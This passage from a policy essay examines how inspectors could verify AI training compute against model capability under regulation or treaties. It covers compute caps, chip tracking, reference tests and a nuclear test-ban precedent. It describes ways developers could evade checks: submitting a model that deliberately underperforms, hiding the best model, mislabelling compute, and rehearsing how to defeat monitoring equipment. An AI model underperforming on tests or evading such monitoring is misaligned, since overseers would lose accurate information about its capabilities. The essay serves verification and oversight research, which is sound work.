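Sampling chips would require many inspectors. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If a secret method cut the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth, the run would leave a sixth as many traces, and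 inspectors would have to examine about 1.4 million chips a year for the same chance of finding it.

### How a cap limits overstatement

A treaty that caps training compute makes overstatement much less useful, because no party can declare more than the cap without admitting a violation. The smallest gap that a party can show is:

smallest multiplier = real compute × efficiency gain / cap

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a state has a method that makes training six times as efficient. If it trains a model right up to the cap, it can't overstate its compute without declaring a violation, so the model looks six times as efficient as it should. If it uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it can declare twice that amount, which still leaves a factor of 3 unexplained. It can hide the whole gain only if it uses less than about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and then its model is no more capable than an ordinary one trained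 at the cap. A false declaration therefore can't hide capability beyond what the cap should allow, though it can hide how little compute the state needed to reach a permitted level.

A state that secretly used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 10^25 would show the same gap between capability and declared compute as a state that hid a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, so under-reporting would be just as visible. The parties would still have to agree on how much ordinary algorithmic progress to allow each year.

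No treaty caps AI compute, and enforcing a cap would depend on inspectors knowing who has chips. Scher and Thiergart outline a procedure in which inspectors locate AI chips, rule out sites that are incapable of a large training run, and monitor the rest. But with distributed training, several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

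### Keeping the best model out of the test

A state that can't explain its capability might hide it by keeping its best model for internal use and submitting a weaker one. Companies such as Anthropic already have stronger models than the ones they have released.

Scher and Thiergart expect outsiders to be able to judge roughly how capable widely deployed systems are by using them or observing their economic effects. Secret internal systems are much harder to assess, and outsiders may see little sign of AI doing AI research or cyber operations. A company that withholds its best model gives up revenue from customers, but a state that wants the model mainly for research or military purposes loses much less by keeping it secret.

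Inspectors can at least make sure that nobody swaps the model before the test. Scher and Thiergart describe an "authentic evaluation" in which a protected area of a chip computes a fingerprint of the model and the code that runs it, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Inspectors compare it with the fingerprint of the model that the developer trained or deployed. They can do this without obtaining the model or revealing their test questions.

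Parts of this already exist. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used such chip features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy-technology group OpenMined. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a full version was one to four years away and were unsure whether existing chips could withstand an attack by a state. Even if the fingerprints match, the developer could still have a better model elsewhere.

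A developer could also submit a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. Scher and Thiergart think this may be impossible to rule out for sufficiently advanced systems.

### Moving compute out of the count

A developer could report its training run accurately but leave out other work that improved the model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely more on other methods, and regulatory counts often omit the compute those methods use.

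Reinforcement learning compute is particularly easy to mislabel as inference, because the model generates its attempts at each task through ordinary inference. If half of a model's training compute is recorded as inference, the declared figure falls by half and the model looks twice as efficient. This may bring the developer under a compute threshold or cap, but it doesn't hide the excess capability.

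Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, companies would record whether each inference job's outputs are later used in training. Cloud companies could provide an independent check, since their billing records contain much of the necessary information. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible, although the simplest estimates give only an upper bound on the size of a training run. A developer could also evade this check by splitting its work among several providers or owning the data centre itself. Because European law would be hard to apply to the roughly 75% of data centres outside Europe, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers might volunteer the records as proof of compliance.

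Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes much more detailed monitoring between rival states, arguing that neither total training compute nor the split between training and inference is enough to expose covert AI development. The system would attach devices to the network cables in a data centre and record fingerprints of the traffic. Inspectors could later pick some fingerprints at random and require the operator to supply the original data to an isolated system, which would check what the chips had done. Cankaya wants the equipment to fit existing data centres and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, but the design is still a working draft.

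A ban on training would be simpler to check than a cap. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers checking that training stays within agreed limits arguably more demanding technically than checking that chips only run permitted models, though limits would allow some training to continue. Comparing capability with declared compute requires the harder check, because without training there would be no new compute figures to compare.

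All these methods cover only the chips inspectors know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a party can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory to their owners and keeping a register of them. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so new production is easier to track than the many chips already sold.

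### Withholding the reference data

A developer can also weaken the reference curve without lying, by not publishing the compute figures and test results of its recent models. If enough leading developers do this, the inspector has to use an older curve, and a year of ordinary progress could account for the entire sixfold gap.

Withholding the most efficient models from the curve can backfire, because their developers will look unusually efficient when they declare a new model. But the developers can then reply, correctly, that the curve is incomplete.

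The EU's AI Office could avoid this problem with a confidential curve, but states have no right to demand each other's figures. An inspector could instead train reference models and know their compute exactly, but would have to use known methods and could rarely afford to train models as large as the leading ones.

### What employees know

People inside the organisation could reveal any of these deceptions. According to Baker and colleagues, large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. Someone who doesn't know about a secret training method may still know that a run took one month when the declaration implies six.

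Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly make private visits to an office secured by the inspectors. If everyone goes, a visit doesn't identify the whistleblower. Inspectors could ask employees to check the declaration against what they know, under rules agreed beforehand that limit which trade secrets employees may reveal. Such programmes need little new technology, but a government might be able to restrict the information to a few loyal people, and fear of retaliation could keep others quiet.

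### Who would get away with it?

A careless developer may miscount its operations or leave out a stage of training. It has no reason to make its mistakes consistent, so existing document requests and a comparison of two estimates should reveal many of the large errors.

A company trying to avoid regulation will usually declare too little compute, which makes its model stand out more. The company also needs its employees, and possibly a cloud provider, to stay silent. Cankaya uses the standard condition that deterrence works when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 20% chance of detection, the loss has to be more than five times the gain. A regulator could set fines that high if the company was only trying to save on compliance. A company that wants to protect a method has less reason to lie, because current rules generally let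 it keep trade secrets from the public.

A state prepared to spend heavily could afford the $70 million of extra chip time in the example, and might use those hours for a second, secret project. It may also control the developer, the data centres and the people who could report it. Cankaya notes that it could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise defeating it in secret. Random checks would still put the state at risk, since it has to avoid detection every time, but most of the equipment for those checks is unproven or doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research advances substantially.

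*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. If a treaty instead allowed training up to a cap, a state could not use its declarations to explain away excess capability in any model it submitted for honest testing, but it could still keep its best model secret.

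## What should happen after a model is flagged?

A flag is weak evidence. In the earlier example with 20 developers, a model with a sixfold gap had only about a 10% chance of being the one with the hidden advance. The inspector has to test the other explanations, preferably starting with checks that cost little and reveal little about the developer's methods.

Baker and colleagues list ways to respond to ambiguous findings under an international agreement, from least to most severe. Inspectors can ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. They can then investigate particular sites or employees more closely, and later ask for more access than the agreement normally allows. The table lists responses to a residual in the same order of severity.

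| Step | Explanations it tests | What the developer has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests with new questions and fixed limits on reasoning and tools | Memorised answers, generous test conditions | Access to the model |
| Audit the compute again | Counting errors, undeclared chips | Chip logs, parameter and token counts |
| Ask for compute by stage, teacher models and the base model | Reinforcement learning, distillation | How it divided its training and where its data came from |
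| Run a reference test | Whether the declared method really is that efficient | The full training recipe |

Many inquiries could end early. The company in the earlier example declared 10^25 FLOP, and its model had a residual of 0.30 points. When the inspector gives every model the same token limit, the residual falls to 0.21. The audit then finds that the company left out 2 × 10^24 FLOP that its model used to write attempts during reinforcement learning. Including this compute raises the predicted score by 0.03 points, so the residual falls to 0.18 and the model looks 2.9 times as efficient. Honest developers differ by about that much, so the inspector can close the case without learning anything about the company's methods.

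If neither check changes the result, errors in the score or the compute are less likely to explain the sixfold gap. But the chance that this developer has the hidden advance rises only from about 10% to 16%, so the inspector has to examine the training method.

The third step shows which part of the method to examine. The reference test should reproduce pretraining if the base model is already unusually capable for its declared compute, but it has to include post-training if only the finished model is.

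A developer might refuse to cooperate at any stage. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, or as a sign of one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

### The reference test

In a reference test, the inspector trains several small models with the developer's declared recipe (the model design, training settings and data). The inspector fits a curve to their results, extends it to the declared compute and compares the prediction with the full model's actual result. The inspector also compares the small models with others of the same size trained with a published recipe. Nobody seems to have done this with a flagged model, but developers use small runs in much the same way to plan large ones.

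Choshen and colleagues recommend training about five small models and using the losses recorded during each run, except those from roughly the first 10 billion tokens, which are erratic. Five runs spaced between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP would use about 1.4% of the compute in the company's declared run. That is roughly 100,000 hours on H100 chips, or $200,000 at $2 an hour.

Even good predictions of this kind tend to be off by about 4%, which is a serious problem at full size. The next table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula to estimate how much pretraining loss would fall with a method that is six times as efficient at every scale.

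| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with known methods | Reduction from the better method | Reduction in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 0.30 | 10% |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 0.13 | 5.8% |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 0.06 | 2.9% |
| 10^25 | 1.91 | 0.03 | 1.3% |

The method's effect is easiest to detect in the smallest models. At 10^25 FLOP the effect is well within the prediction error, so a match between the curve and the full model's loss is weak evidence. Test scores would show a larger difference at full size, but small models get almost nothing right on the tests that distinguish leading models.

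If the small models turn out to be about six times as efficient as those trained on the published recipe, the declared recipe is enough to explain the flag, and the inspector has much less reason to suspect undeclared chips. A developer with hidden chips could not easily fake this result, because it would need a recipe that really was six times as efficient. It could, however, slip text written by a stronger model into the training data. The inspector can check for this by using the recipe to train models on a public dataset, as Patel and Han did with published recipes. If the gain disappears, it came from the developer's data.

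If the small models perform no better than usual, the recipe doesn't explain the full model's score. The developer may have used undeclared compute, left out part of the recipe or failed to mention a teacher model. It may also have a method that works only at large scale.

The method from an earlier example made no difference up to 10^22 FLOP but was worth nearly four times the compute at 10^25. Even in the largest of the five small runs, it would reduce the loss by less than 1%. The inspector would probably see an ordinary recipe and a full model that scored too well. Because a developer with hidden chips would produce the same evidence, an honest developer could look guilty. The developer with hidden chips could also claim to have a method that can't be seen in small models.

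An algorithmic advance could plausibly help more at larger scales. The advantage of Transformers over the older LSTMs grew with scale, and reinforcement learning may behave similarly, because a model that never solves a task gets no reward to learn from.

Larger runs would help. Choshen and colleagues found that they could predict a model's final loss from the first 30% or less of its training. Repeating 30% of a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 2 million H100-hours and cost around $4 million. This partial rerun would show gains that depend on the model's size, but not those that appear late in training or in post-training. Checkpoints saved by the developer during the original run could provide the same information almost for free, if the inspector could confirm they were genuine.

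### When the explanation is a secret

An innocent developer may be able to clear itself only by revealing the method that gives it an advantage. For a state, that method may be a military secret. There are at least three ways to handle this problem.

One response to a flag is to let trusted evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It plans to embed outside evaluators, who would monitor these measurements, verify safety practices and report incidents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

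None of the three measurements compares capability with compute, but a breakdown of compute would still help with the third step of an inquiry. A sudden rise in the share of research done by AI might also help explain a sudden gain in efficiency. Embedded evaluators could watch a reference test without the recipe leaving the developer's premises.

METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows the limits of this approach. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Under similar terms, an evaluator could announce that a secret method explained a flag, but outsiders could not check the claim. Such access also depends on the company's consent. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.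 A regulator that relied on embedded evaluators would need a legal right to send them.

Another approach is to release the result without the recipe. The developer would load its recipe onto an isolated computer cluster, where a program that both sides had inspected would train the small models and report only the outcome. Baker and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer leaks the least, while even a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm. A report that placed the efficiency gain in one of eight ranges would contain only three bits, enough to tell a factor of two from a factor of six.

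But a program with such a narrow output can't explain a strange result. Somebody also has to check that the developer submitted the recipe it used, and both sides have to trust the cluster, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Rivals can learn something even from the bare result, because a developer that knows a sixfold gain is possible has more reason to search for it.

The third approach is to let experts at a neutral body read the recipe. They could recognise a published technique, distinguish a new method from better data, and ask follow-up questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, similarly suggests that companies could share the most sensitive measures only with governments or outside auditors. The danger is that the experts could take their knowledge of the training method to another job. Rival states might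 also disagree about who is neutral.

Embedded evaluators look most practical for companies under one regulator, since METR has already done much of this work at Anthropic. Rival states are unlikely to admit each other's experts, so they would probably need the isolated cluster, which nobody has yet built for this purpose.

### What is a flag for?

Having a better method may not break any rule, so even after an inquiry confirms that a developer has one, the inspector needs to know what should happen next.

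The mildest response is to revise the reference curve to include the flagged model, which avoids accusing anyone and keeps later comparisons up to date. If the curve is an average of ten models, adding one that scores 0.30 points higher raises it by only about 0.03, so a single secret method barely affects how other developers' models compare with the curve. As the method spreads, the curve rises and models that use it are no longer flagged. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find developers with unusual methods or hidden chips, but poor if the purpose is to limit capability, because the inspector would be treating each advance as normal once enough developers had it.

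A flag could instead trigger a duty to report. The developer would tell the regulator roughly how large the gain was and whether it came from pretraining, post-training or data, without describing the technique. This would give governments early warning that their compute thresholds had become too high, and would replace some of the voluntary disclosures that CSET considers inadequate. A duty to report would not stop a developer from continuing its work after reporting a dangerous advance.

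The strongest response is a lower compute cap. To offset a method that is six times as efficient, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But the efficiency gain is uncertain. The earlier range of about 3 to 31 times would put the new cap anywhere from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

It is also unclear who should face the lower cap. If it applies only to the developer with the method, that developer loses the benefit of its research. If it applies to everyone, developers without the method have to stop well below the capability the original cap allowed. Lowering the cap automatically after a flag would be even worse, because most flags are false when hidden advances are rare.

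Penalties also discourage honest testing. A developer that expects to lose compute if its model does well has a reason to submit a weaker model, or to recommend settings that limit the model's reasoning. The inspector would then get worse data for every developer's curve. Punishing concealment instead of efficiency could reduce this problem. A developer that reported a gain before the test would not be penalized for the resulting flag, while one that said nothing would be penalized if a reference test later revealed the gain. Developers would still have a reason to hide a method if reporting it led to a lower cap, so this works best when the main consequence of a flag is a duty to report.

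Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a state from committing many small violations that add up to a serious one. In an emergency, inspectors could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 million a day, which would be hard to justify with a residual alone.

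### A precedent from nuclear testing

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar measurement problem under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to an explosive yield of 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet tests from the strength of the seismic waves, using a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

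This has the same form as the reference curve, with yield in place of compute. The constant a depends on the rock around the explosion. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that researchers derived the relationship for the Nevada test site from American explosions whose yields the government had published. The rock deep below Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the older, more stable rock below the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. An analyst who applied the uncorrected Nevada formula to a Soviet test would therefore overestimate its yield.

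Of more than 200 Soviet tests after 1974, about ten had estimated yields above the treaty limit of 150 kilotons. In 1987 the Reagan administration called a number of Soviet tests a likely violation. But the same methods put about as many American tests above the limit, and statistical studies found the Soviet results consistent with compliance. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error in the yield estimates will put about half of its tests above the limit.

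According to the reference entry *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but that either side could ask for consultations about them. An AI agreement could likewise treat a flag as a reason to ask questions rather than as an accusation.

The treaty also required each side to share data on some of its tests so that the other could calibrate its formula, but it provided no independent way to check the yields. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole close to the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it expanded, and its speed indicated the yield. Because this measurement did not depend on seismic waves,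 analysts could use it to check the seismic formula. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Seismologists in the 1980s could estimate Soviet yields to within about a factor of 2 with 95% confidence, while the equivalent range in the earlier error budget for AI models is about a factor of 17. Seismic calibrations also stay useful because rock doesn't change for millions of years, whereas ordinary algorithmic progress can make a reference curve outdated within months. Finally, a developer can make a model perform badly on purpose, while a country can't easily disguise a 150-kiloton explosion as a much smaller one.

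The most important difference is that the rock below Kazakhstan was a nuisance both sides wanted to correct for, while the corresponding constant in AI is the developer's efficiency, which may contain the hidden advance. An inspector who calibrated the curve separately for each developer would remove the advance that the comparison was meant to find.

A joint experiment could still be useful if both sides followed the same published training recipe and tested the resulting models. They would learn whether they counted operations and scored tests the same way, and neither would have to reveal a secret method.
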